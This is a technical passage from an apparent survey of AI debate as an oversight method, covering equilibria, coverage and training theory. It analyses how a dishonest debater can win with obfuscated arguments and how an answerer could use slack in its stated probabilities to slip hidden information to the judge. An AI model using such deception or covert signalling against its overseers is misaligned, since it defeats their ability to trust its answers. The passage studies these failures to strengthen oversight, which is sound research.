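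One partial solution is to group positions by the rounded scores that the two candidates give them. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives roughly a hundred groups, however many positions the game has, but the method needs a stronger and more complicated form of coverage. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* proves error bounds for cases between full completeness and the extreme violations of it, where the amount of data needed grows exponentially.

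The standard algorithms need completeness largely because of randomness. A learner wants $f(x)$ to match the average value of the positions that follow $x$, but it usually sees only one of them. The squared gap between $f(x)$ and that single sample is, on average,

$$(\text{true mismatch})^2+\text{variance of the next value}.$$

The variance depends on $f$ itself, so minimising the squared gap can favour a wrong function whose values vary less. If the class is complete, the learner can estimate the variance and subtract it. Alternatively, the learner can draw two independent next positions from the same position, which requires a simulator.

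Debate training has that simulator, so the trainer can sample a second reply from the same transcript if the first came from a known policy. Noise in the judge's verdict does no harm, because it doesn't depend on $f$. The statistical reason to assume completeness is therefore much weaker in self-play debate than in a general Markov game, though neither of the two Markov-game theorems uses this. The reason remains strong for a fixed archive of human debates, because the speakers can't be asked for a second reply.

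The computational problem remains because the backup at a critic's turn is a minimum over all possible messages. A trainer who samples fifty replies gets the lowest score among those fifty, and so estimates the debate's value against a critic who can choose only from them.

### Training on whole debates

A learner can also avoid backups by using only the final result, as most open language-model training now does. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy. (The literature calls this model a critic, but it is unrelated to the debater of that name.) Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and typically gives every token in a response the same credit.

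If the answerer wins five of eight debates on the same question, then before any rescaling, every token it wrote in the winning debates gets a credit of +0.375 and every token it wrote in the losing ones gets −0.625. A weak opening therefore gets the same credit as the good closing message that won the debate.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, the open-source community largely abandoned value models, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. Interest in value models has since revived. Their comparison covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO has a setting that controls how much it relies on backed-up values. At one extreme, it uses only whole returns, and the value model only reduces noise.

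PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. On maths problems, once batches reached about 1,000 responses, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on backups and matched the variants that relied on them less. This fits the theory, because a larger batch averages out noise but can't remove the bias from an inaccurate value model. An imperfect value model can still help. In the longest version of a simulated running task, two of the three PPO variants did better than GRPO even with batches of 65,536. On the maths problems, however, the value model was given the reference answer and a solution, and neither would be available in a debate about a question nobody can check.

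Whole-debate returns give an unbiased estimate of how well the current answerer does against the current critic, without assuming a value class. They contain much less information about other policies, which is why the answerer's 80 percent win rate at (F, G) did not reveal S. The exploiter theorem uses its value functions to search for replies like S.

To fill this gap, a trainer can reweight old debates by how much more likely a new policy is to produce each one, but the number of debates needed can grow exponentially with their length. If the new policy makes tokens up to 5 percent more likely, the weight on a 600-token debate can reach $1.05^{600}$, or about $5\times10^{12}$.

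Theories in which players learn over policies directly seem a better match for current training, but they may still rely on value functions. The algorithm in *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (Zhan, Lee and Yang, 2022) keeps a probability distribution over a class of policies and shifts it towards those that would have done well against the opponent's past play. Its regret guarantee compares the learner with the best fixed policy in that class. If both players use the algorithm, the average of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching to a fixed policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's part of that average is also approximately a Nash strategy.

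The algorithm can judge how a policy would have done only with a value class and a second class for its backups. It also needs access to the opponent's past policies, which is available when one trainer controls both models.

Instead of using a value class, one could estimate win rates by running debates between every pair of policies. With 100 candidate policies on each side there are 10,000 pairings, and estimating every win rate to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence overall, takes about 26 million debates. That would require a lot of compute but is conceivable. However, the possible settings of a language model's weights define far more than 100 policies, and a value class is what lets one debate count as evidence about many of them.

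Analyses of policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, commonly assume instead that training starts from a wide enough range of positions, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes. For debates, this would mean starting some in the middle, from transcripts the current players would seldom reach. The policy class also has to contain policies that play well. A regret guarantee relative to the best critic in the class is of little use if no critic in the class can carry out S.

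## Can the debaters carry out the honest strategy?

Policy realizability means that some setting of the network's weights plays the equilibrium policy. If $\theta$ stands for the answerer's weights and $\phi$ for the critic's, there must be settings $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ with

$$\mu_{\theta^*}=\mu^*,\qquad \nu_{\phi^*}=\nu^*.$$

A language model gives every message some probability, so it can only approach a policy that always sends the best one. The usable version of the assumption is that some setting of the weights has low exploitability against all opponents, including opponents whose strategies no network of the same size could play.

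Being able to carry out the honest strategy is a different requirement from value realizability. A network may correctly give a flawed argument a low score once someone has pointed out the flaw, yet be unable to find the flaw on its own. If there were only a handful of possible replies, it could score each one and send the best, but with $10^{30}$ it has to search.

The debaters can carry out the honest strategy only if three conditions hold. An honest strategy that wins must exist. A model with a realistic amount of computing power must be able to carry it out. Some setting of the weights of the network being trained must also carry it out, given the network's size, its context window and the number of tokens it may write.

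### From unlimited debaters to efficient ones

The 2018 argument shows only that an honest strategy exists, because Irving and colleagues allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. One of their examples is counting the primes among all numbers of up to $n$ bits. The answerer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves is also wrong, and the critic says which. The answerer then splits that half, and this continues until the range is a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

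For 200-bit numbers this takes about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. But the critic can't tell which half is wrong without knowing a correct count, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, here about $10^{30}$. An honest winning strategy therefore exists, but it takes too much computation for any debater to carry out. Irving and colleagues did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

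*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring the honest debater to run in polynomial time and still win against an opponent with unlimited time. The debate is about the result of a computation with $T$ steps. The computation can be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps call for human judgement. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning, and one instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.

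The simplest version of their protocol with cross-examination works as follows:

1. The answerer carries out the whole computation and writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks only that step. If the step is correct the answerer wins, and otherwise the critic wins.

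An honest answerer can't lose, because the critic has no wrong step to name. If the conclusion is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries before it, and an honest critic finds it by running the computation again. For a computation of $T$ steps, each debater does about $T\log T$ work, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. In a 10,000-step review, the critic repeats 10,000 steps and the judge checks one. In its general form, cross-examination also lets each side question fresh copies of the other that haven't seen the rest of the debate. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages from its context.

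This improves on the 2018 result because a critic that can do the same work as an honest answerer can now produce the specific refutation (S). The honest side's task is still demanding, since somebody has to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to documenting every piece of a large program so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful system may do computations for which no such text of reasonable length exists.

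The honest debater must also predict human judgement. The theorem assumes that the debaters can consult the same source of judgements as the judge, whereas a real model has to rely on what it has learned about people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate the models' abilities.

The honest strategy can require precise probability estimates, as in their protocol for judgements on which people disagree. At each step the answerer states the probability that a human would say yes, and the protocol samples the outcome using that probability. If the critic thinks the probability is wrong, it may stop the debate, and the judge then samples human opinions on that step. The theorem assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$.

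With $K=1$, the constants in the written proof require the honest answerer's probabilities to be within 1/1,200 of the true values, less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a 1,000-step computation, the answerer samples about 50 million judgements per step to reach this accuracy. The judge needs about 20 million human judgements, a number the theory treats as constant. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so these figures are not predictions of how many judgements a debate would need, but they show that a polynomial or constant number can still be too large to be practical.

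The honest strategy does not have to be unique, which makes realizability somewhat easier to satisfy. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the answerer in this protocol can shade its stated probabilities slightly without hurting its chance of winning. The network only has to be able to play one of these strategies. But convergence to equilibrium doesn't determine which one it plays, and the answerer could use this freedom to give the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

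### Flaws that neither side can find

Debates between people had shown the limits of bounded debaters before this theorem existed. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps is false, so the honest debater can only object that each step has a small chance of being false.

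Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick primality test that the number has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that no prime factor lies below some number $X$ and none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false. An honest critic who always knew which one to attack could keep halving the range and find a factor within about a thousand rounds. Such a critic would be able to factor RSA-2048, which no known efficient algorithm can do.

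The example also shows that a network can evaluate a position correctly without having a good policy for it. A network that can run the primality test can quickly determine that unlimited debaters would expose the lie, without being able to work out what to say after the opening.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. They found less conspicuous cases in physics, and they believed such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater can construct one with little effort. It picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the claim, argues that the claim supports its answer, and repeats. If its answer is wrong and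 the claims are independent, at least one of ten such claims is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be equally long. Barnes and Christiano set out two honest physics arguments in which less than half of the structure already contained about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim for the honest side to win. A dishonest critic can also use the general rebuttal (G), which is to say that there must be an error somewhere. The evidence consists of worked examples from debates between people and gives no failure rate for language models, but it shows that the problem arises outside cryptography.

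Obfuscation is a failure of policy realizability for the critic. A refutation (S) exists, since some step is wrong, but no policy in the critic's class can produce it. Without S, the flawed argument (F) beats the honest one (H) in the two-move debate, and the equilibrium is (F, G), with value 0.80. Exploitability within the class is zero, because neither player has a better policy available, but it is still 0.70 when measured against all policies.

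A learning algorithm with a perfect guarantee for this class would therefore converge to the flawed argument. A trainer who tested the result by training a new critic of the same kind would find no weakness.

The critic also needs to do well against the hardest flawed arguments the answerer can write; finding most flaws is not enough. Suppose it refutes 95 percent of ordinary flawed arguments but only 10 percent of obfuscated ones. Ordinary flawed arguments then win 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.135 of debates, but obfuscated ones win 0.73, which is more than H wins against either reply. The answerer will therefore learn to obfuscate if it can.

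The harm is different when the answerer's class is too small. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check, because the expert's concepts come from long experience. If the answerer lacks H and the critic still has S, the answerer is left with F and wins 0.10. The judge isn't fooled, but the debate doesn't produce an answer.

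Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can be relied on only for problems in MA. These are roughly the problems for which one side can write out a complete proof and a randomised checker can verify it quickly. The doubly-efficient theorem for proposed solutions avoids obfuscation because it applies to problems of this kind. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$, the answerer would have to write down a check of every candidate, which is far too much text to produce. Restricting debate to such problems gives up the original hope that debaters could establish an enormous argument by exploring small parts of it.

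Larger arguments can still be trustworthy if they are wrong only when they contain many errors, because random checks are then likely to find one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses this property to remove the critic. If a conclusion stays correct despite errors in up to 1 percent of the human judgements behind it, an argument for a false conclusion must contain errors in more than 1 percent of them, and 299 random checks will find at least one with 95 percent probability. The protocol must also establish that the prover asked the human judges the right questions. No such method can work for every computation, because when a conclusion depends on every judgement, every judgement must be checked.

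The same authors object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The doubly-efficient theorem does not require equal ability, because its honest side beats even an unlimited opponent. It does require the honest debater to be able to do the whole computation.

The prover-estimator theorem, which is meant to mitigate obfuscation, requires a suitable opponent. Its proof shows that one exists by describing an algorithm that would construct it. According to the proof, this algorithm "cannot be run" because each step needs the correct answers, so the theorem doesn't show that training can find the opponent.

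### When one network is not enough

Limited capacity can also mean that no equilibrium exists. The usual existence theorem assumes that players can mix their strategies. The set of all policies is closed under mixing, but the set that one architecture can represent may not be. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that an average of two networks may match no single network of the same size. They prove that an equilibrium exists if each player may use a mixture, such as a pool of networks from which it draws one at random for each game. They see no reason to expect a single pair of networks to reach this equilibrium in general, and it can differ from the equilibrium among players of unlimited capacity.

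Language models already choose their words at random, so randomness is not what they lack. The trouble is that one network may not have room for all the skills in the mixture. Suppose that a critic of a given size can learn to refute statistical flaws or legal flaws, but not both:

| | Critic knows statistics | Critic knows law |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Statistical flaw | 0.10 | 0.80 |
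| Legal flaw | 0.80 | 0.10 |

No pair of single networks is an equilibrium here. If the critic is a statistician, the answerer hides its flaw in the law. The critic then does better by switching to law, the answerer moves its flaw to the statistics, and the cycle continues. If a coin toss picks the critic for each debate and the answerer doesn't know the result, the answerer wins only 0.45 with either flaw and 0.65 with an honest answer, so honesty is its best choice. Honesty remains the best choice as long as the critic is a statistician in between 22 and 78 percent of debates. The honest equilibrium exists, but it requires two critics or one network large enough to contain both.

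Gidel and colleagues show that a wider network can reproduce an average of smaller ones, but their general bounds are weak at the scale of language models. For networks with 8 billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.10, the bound on the size of the pool is more than three trillion networks, although Gidel and colleagues expect far fewer to be enough in practice.

Their main theorem guarantees that a single pair of networks with $p$ parameters each can be within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, but only against opponents with roughly $\epsilon\sqrt{p}$ parameters, ignoring a constant and a logarithm. For networks with 8 billion parameters and $\epsilon=0.10$, that means opponents with about 9,000 parameters. The theorem also applies to much simpler networks than transformers.

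Results in practice can be better than these bounds. Gidel and colleagues used gradient descent to train single pairs of small networks on a game about dividing troops among three battlefields, and across 40 runs the resulting strategies became hard to exploit. That game is far simpler than a debate, so the result is weak evidence about whether one critic can hold every refutation it needs.

### Slips in a long argument

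A network may know the honest strategy and still fail to execute it. If each token has a probability $\delta$ of containing a fatal slip, the probability of at least one in $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-\delta)^L.$$

If the network slips on an average of 0.1 percent of tokens, the chance of at least one slip in 500 tokens is about 39 percent. Over 10,000 tokens, a slip is almost certain. To keep the chance over 500 tokens below 5 percent, the network must average fewer than one slip in about 9,700 tokens.

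The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely at every token, that a single slip ruins the argument, and that the debater never corrects one. These assumptions are pessimistic for a model that checks its work. If it corrects nine slips out of ten before finishing the message, the 39 percent falls to 5 percent. If slips come in clusters of five, with the same average number per token, the figure is about 10 percent. No form of dependence between slips can raise the figure above 50 percent, which is 500 times 0.1 percent.

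In the two-move debate, slips hurt the answerer more than the critic. If a slip turns H into a flawed argument, an answerer that slips 39 percent of the time wins only 43 percent of its debates against S, instead of 65 percent. The critic's refutation, by contrast, has to succeed in only two debates out of thirteen to keep F unattractive. If a slip makes S no better than G, and the slip rate is 0.1 percent per token, refutations of up to about 1,870 tokens still succeed that often.

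The proof of the doubly-efficient theorem for uncertain judgements allows the honest debater a failure probability of $1/(50T)$ per step, or one in 50,000 when there are 1,000 steps. The debater can stay within this limit by drawing more samples, and the number it needs per step grows only with the logarithm of $T$. But drawing more samples reduces only random error, not bias, so a model that consistently mispredicts what people would say will still get the wrong answer.

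Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that shifts of order $1/T$ in the judgements can add up and change the final probability by a fixed amount. With 1,000 steps, a bias of about a tenth of a percentage point could be enough. Their theorem accounts for this through $K$, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of steps. Once $K$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$, the protocol no longer saves the judge any work.

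## Do training debates contain the arguments that matter?

A critic whose network could carry out the specific refutation (S) will not learn to use it if S never turns up in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens what has already won, so a debater has to try an argument before training can reward it. Theorems deal with this through coverage, and the usual measure of coverage is a ratio. Let $\pi$ be the policy to be learned and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, the pretrained or fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The coverage coefficient is

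$$C_{\text{cov}}(\pi)=\max_{x,m}\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the transcript and $m$ the next message. If the target critic always answers the flawed argument (F) with S, and the reference model does so once in 10,000 debates, the coefficient is 10,000. It is roughly the number of messages a trainer has to draw before a good one appears by chance. If a trainer works from a fixed archive of debates, the frequencies in the archive take the place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

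### Why an archive of equilibrium play is not enough

A learner with no opponent can find a good policy from fixed data if the data cover such a policy. In a two-player game, that coverage is not enough. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove this with a game where each player has two moves and the data lack only one of the four pairs of moves.

The same thing can happen in the two-move debate. Suppose an archive holds any number of debates for every pairing except F against the specific rebuttal (S). The learner then knows three win rates: the honest argument (H) wins 0.70 against the general rebuttal (G) and 0.65 against S, and F wins 0.80 against G. The missing win rate might be 0.10, in which case the answerer should play H. It might also be 0.80, if specific rebuttals do not sway this judge, and then F is better against both replies.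 An answerer that plays F with probability $f$ falls short of the equilibrium value by $0.55f$ in the first case and by $0.15(1-f)$ in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at $f\approx0.21$, where exploitability is about 0.12 in either case, however large the archive. In Cui and Du's example the unavoidable loss is 0.25. They add that the example also works when the players take turns, so alternating speeches in a debate does not remove the problem.

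*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) constructs two games with three moves each and a dataset that includes each game's equilibrium. Payoffs run from −1 to 1. Whatever a learner outputs, the output's exploitabilities in the two games add up to at least 2.

The learner needs unilateral coverage. To confirm that a pair of policies is an equilibrium, it has to compare that pair with every departure by one player alone. In a table of 100 arguments and 100 replies, the row and column that pass through the equilibrium contain these comparisons, which cover 199 of the 10,000 pairings. The archive can omit bad replies to bad arguments, but it must show the equilibrium critic answering every argument, including flawed ones that an honest answerer would never make. Both papers prove that unilateral coverage is enough for their algorithms, and Cui and Du prove that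 no weaker coverage assumption is enough in general.

The algorithms in both papers are pessimistic, meaning that each player assumes poorly covered pairings would go badly for it. This favours familiar arguments over unfamiliar ones, whether or not they are honest. With F against S missing from the archive, a pessimistic answerer picks H. If the archive instead lacked H against S, the answerer would treat H as likely to lose and pick F, whose worst known win rate is 0.10.

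Cui and Du measure unilateral coverage by the largest ratio between how often a departure produces a pairing and how often the data contain it. A departure may put all its probability on a single message. Among $10^{30}$ plausible messages, at least one makes up at most $10^{-30}$ of the data, so the largest ratio is at least $10^{30}$ however much data is collected, and debate cannot realistically meet the assumption in this form.

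Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, use a more forgiving coefficient $C$. It compares the errors that the functions in the value class make on a departure with the errors they make on the data. If no function in the class can be accurate on the archive and badly wrong about an absent message, $C$ stays small. Leaving out constants and the length of the game, their bound is

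$$\text{exploitability}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}+\eta\right),$$

where $n$ is the amount of data, $N$ measures the size of the value and policy classes, and $\eta$ is the root-mean-square violation of realizability and completeness. Because of the square root, the archive has to grow in proportion to $C$. More data do nothing about $\eta$, which poor coverage also magnifies: with $C=10{,}000$, a violation of 0.001 becomes an exploitability of 0.1. And $C$ is small only if experience with some arguments carries over to others, which is itself an assumption about structure.

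In favourable games the requirement is weaker. Zhang and colleagues observe that a learner needs only enough data on a bad departure to rule it out, not to measure its value precisely. In their example, the equilibrium pairing has probability $p_1$ in the data and each departure from it has a much smaller probability $p_2$. The usual analysis requires about $1/(p_2\epsilon^2)$ samples, and theirs requires the larger of $1/p_2$ and $1/(p_1\epsilon^2)$. With $p_1=0.5$, $p_2=1/10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the requirement falls from a million samples to 10,000. The two-move debate is also a favourable case. S cuts F's win rate by 0.70, so a few examples would reveal the drop, but the archive still has to contain them.

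### Copying expert debaters

A trainer might hope to avoid these problems by training models to imitate excellent debaters. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees only the moves of two experts playing an equilibrium, and no rewards.

The counterexample has three states. The second player chooses whether the game moves to a state worth nothing to either side or to one where the first player wins if it plays well. An expert second player never chooses the latter, so the records never show how the first player should act there. A copy of the first player trained on those records has to guess, and an opponent can exploit it by moving to that state, even though the same move would lose against the original.

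Expert answerers avoid flawed arguments because they lose against an expert critic, so the transcripts contain no refutations to copy. A critic trained on these debates could therefore miss flaws that the experts it imitates would have caught at once. Freihaut and colleagues prove that the number of expert examples must grow at least in proportion to $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$. The coefficient $C_{\max}$ measures the data's coverage of every state an opponent might reach with a best response to any policy, sensible or not. If it is infinite, there are games in which no learner succeeds, even when the data cover every departure that makes sense against an expert.

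The dependence on coverage disappears if the learner can query the experts about any situation it reaches. In games small enough to represent in a table, the number of queries the algorithm needs then grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$. For debate, this would require an expert who can refute any argument on request. Such experts exist for some questions, but debate is meant for supervising answers to questions that have no such expert.

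### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Self-play writes new transcripts, so the trainer isn't stuck with an archive. At the start of training, though, the reference model decides what those transcripts contain, and much language-model training also penalises moving away from it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward. The usual objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

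where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a message's probability under $\pi$ and under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taken over messages drawn from $\pi$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. If $r(x,m)$ is the expected reward of message $m$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*_\beta(m\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,m)/\beta}.$$

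Training can therefore multiply the odds of one message against another by at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A message that starts with probability zero stays at zero for any finite $\beta$.

Suppose a critic's reference model plays S once in 10,000 debates and G otherwise. Against F, the critic wins 90 percent of debates with S and 20 percent with G, so the odds of S rise by a factor of $e^{0.70/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 1,100, and the best penalised critic plays S 9.9 percent of the time. F beats H unless the critic plays S in more than two of every thirteen debates (15.4 percent), so 9.9 percent is too little. A critic that reads the argument first and answers H with G needs to play S against one in seven flawed arguments (14.3 percent). At $\beta=0.05$ the factor is 1.2 million, and the critic plays S about 99 percent of the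 time.

| How often the reference model plays S | Use of S against F at β = 0.1 | Use of S against F at β = 0.05 | F stops paying when β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 52% | 99.9% | 0.135 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9% | 99% | 0.093 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 55% | 0.058 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1.2% | 0.042 |

The last column uses the threshold of two in thirteen. A modest change in $\beta$ can determine whether honesty is the better strategy, and a trainer who doesn't know how rare S is can't tell which side of the threshold a run is on.

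An equilibrium of the penalised game can therefore be a poor approximation to an equilibrium of the debate game. Suppose the answerer's reference model offers H and F equally often, and each debater has its own penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, training that reaches the penalised equilibrium leaves the answerer playing F in 58 percent of its debates, and exploitability in the original game is 0.40. At $\beta=0.05$, the answerer almost never plays F, and exploitability is 0.05. The remaining exploitability comes from the critic, which still answers H with G almost every time because it would gain so little by playing S instead.

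The penalty does help coverage in one way, by spreading the policy's probability over every wording that works, in proportion to each wording's probability under the reference model. An unrestricted best response may instead put all its probability on a single wording, which is how the coefficient of $10^{30}$ arose. With the penalty, a thousand equally good paraphrases of S do not increase the coefficient, because they all gain probability by the same factor.

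### How many drafts it takes to find a rare argument

The formula for the best penalised critic assumes that the rewards are already known. Foster and colleagues study how much data and computing time one learner needs to find that policy with a language model when the reward is fixed. They measure data by $T_{\text{data}}$, the number of responses the learner submits for a reward. In a debate, this would be the number of verdicts the judge gives. As a stand-in for computing time, they use $T_{\text{comp}}$, the number of responses the learner draws from the model.

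They work with linear softmax policies. A feature map $\phi(x,m)$ turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, and the weights $\theta$ tilt the reference model:

$$\pi_\theta(m\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,m)\rangle/\beta}.$$

If the reward is linear in the features, the best penalised policy has this form. Applied token by token, this form describes a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Real training is more complex, though Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that fine-tuning large networks behaves similarly.

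The learner can access the model only through a sampling oracle, so it knows nothing about responses it hasn't drawn. With the weak oracle, the learner chooses a prompt and receives a response from the reference model, along with its features. The strong oracle also lets the learner choose $\theta$ and sample from $\pi_\theta$.

Even with the strong oracle, their lower bound on computation is of the order

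$$T_{\text{comp}}\;\gtrsim\;\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta),\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}.$$

In the hard case, only one response has a high reward, and the learner doesn't know which. It can sample from the reference model until that response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts, or search for weights that make the response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. The formal theorem requires enough features and has a somewhat smaller exponential term. It also exempts a learner that queries the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible with $10^{30}$ messages.

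For the critic above, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 9,900 at $\beta=0.05$ and about 990 at $\beta=0.1$. The stronger penalty makes learning ten times easier by this measure because the resulting critic refutes only a tenth as many flaws. The bound describes the worst case, in which nobody knows which of a huge number of messages is the refutation. In a game with only two replies, the trainer could make the critic try S.

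Ordinary training can need many rewards as well as many sampled responses. A common method draws two responses from the current policy, gets a reward for each, and updates the policy. Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration, and in the worst case it needs as many rewards as the lower bound on computation. Other algorithms add a bonus for novelty to the training objective. One of them needs only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rewards regardless of coverage, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that no efficient way exists for linear softmax policies, assuming a standard conjecture about computational hardness. Their proof covers every method that submits only responses drawn from some $\pi_\theta$ and never filters them.

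SpannerSampling, their own algorithm, gets around this by choosing which drafts to submit:

1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the reference model. It asks for rewards only when a pair's features differ in a way that the pairs already collected do not capture. The number of rewards then depends on the number of features, even if it draws millions of drafts.
2. It fits a linear reward model to the results.
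3. It draws new responses from the reference model, accepts each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward, and ignores estimates in directions that the first stage did not explore. It gets rewards for the accepted responses, refits the model and repeats.

The number of rewards no longer depends on coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$T_{\text{data}}\approx\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{d^2}{\min\{\epsilon,\beta\}},\qquad T_{\text{comp}}\approx C_{\text{cov}}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\cdot T_{\text{data}}^2.$$

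This is the right trade for a debate with human judges, since drafts are much easier to get than verdicts. A critic could draft 10,000 replies and show the judge only the unusual ones. But the guarantee is far from practical. With $d=100$, $\beta=\epsilon=0.05$ and $R_{\max}=1$, it requires about 4 million verdicts and $6\times10^{19}$ drafts. The learned policy also needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ drafts per response, so every reply in a later debate would take about 10,000 drafts.

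Exploring in smaller steps can reduce the dependence on coverage. Suppose S consists of four steps, and the reference model takes each of them correctly one time in ten. The whole refutation then appears once in 10,000 attempts. A learner that can recognise a correct first step can keep it and search for the second, which takes about ten attempts per step. Foster and colleagues replace $C_{\text{cov}}$, a ratio for the whole response, with the largest such ratio at any single token. For a response of $H$ tokens, the token-level ratio can be at most 2 even when the whole-response ratio is $2^H$ or more. Their multi-step algorithm returns to earlier prefixes and works backwards from the last token. The steps may also be longer pieces of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

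This gain requires the stronger assumption that a linear softmax policy can choose each token optimally. In effect, the features of a half-finished refutation must predict how well it will turn out, which brings back the problem of representing values. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept. The result also doesn't help when the first step of a refutation is the improbable one. If the critic writes the right opening word once in 10,000 attempts and the rest follows easily, the token-level coefficient is just as large.

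### Coverage when an opponent chooses the question

The lower bound also applies to two players. A debate in which the answerer has only one possible argument is a single-learner problem for the critic, so an algorithm that solved all debates efficiently would also solve this one efficiently.

SpannerSampling applies only partly to debate. Training a critic that speaks last against a fixed answerer is exactly the problem that Foster and colleagues study, with the answerer's argument as the prompt. Training an answerer that speaks first is a different problem, because the reward for its opening argument changes when the critic changes.

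The answerer also chooses the critic's prompts in a debate, whereas the guarantee for SpannerSampling is an average over a fixed distribution of prompts. Suppose the critic's reference model finds the refutation of one kind of flaw once in 100 attempts and of another kind once in 100 million. At $\beta=0.05$, the best penalised critic refutes the first kind almost always and the second 1.2 percent of the time. An answerer using the second kind wins 79 percent of debates, more than it could with an honest argument, so training pushes it towards the arguments where the critic's coverage is worst.

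*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies games in which two players learn from fixed data while a KL penalty keeps both near a fixed reference policy. With the penalty, a player's best response changes smoothly when the opponent changes, instead of jumping from one message to another. The paper uses this to prove that with $n$ samples the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$, without any pessimism. Ignoring constants, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same rate for games with several steps.

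Both papers also give a self-play algorithm whose final policies have the guarantee, apart from an optimisation error that further iterations reduce in the multi-step case. Having a guarantee for the final policies, rather than for their average over training, is encouraging because Irving and colleagues feared that training might cycle. But the multi-step result still assumes unilateral coverage, and the algorithms approach an equilibrium of the penalised game, which is mostly dishonest in the two-move debate at $\beta=0.1$.

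### Does reinforcement learning find what the base model almost never writes?

The practical importance of these bounds depends on whether reinforcement learning is limited to what the base model (the model before this training) already produces. Researchers disagree about this for reasoning problems in mathematics and programming.

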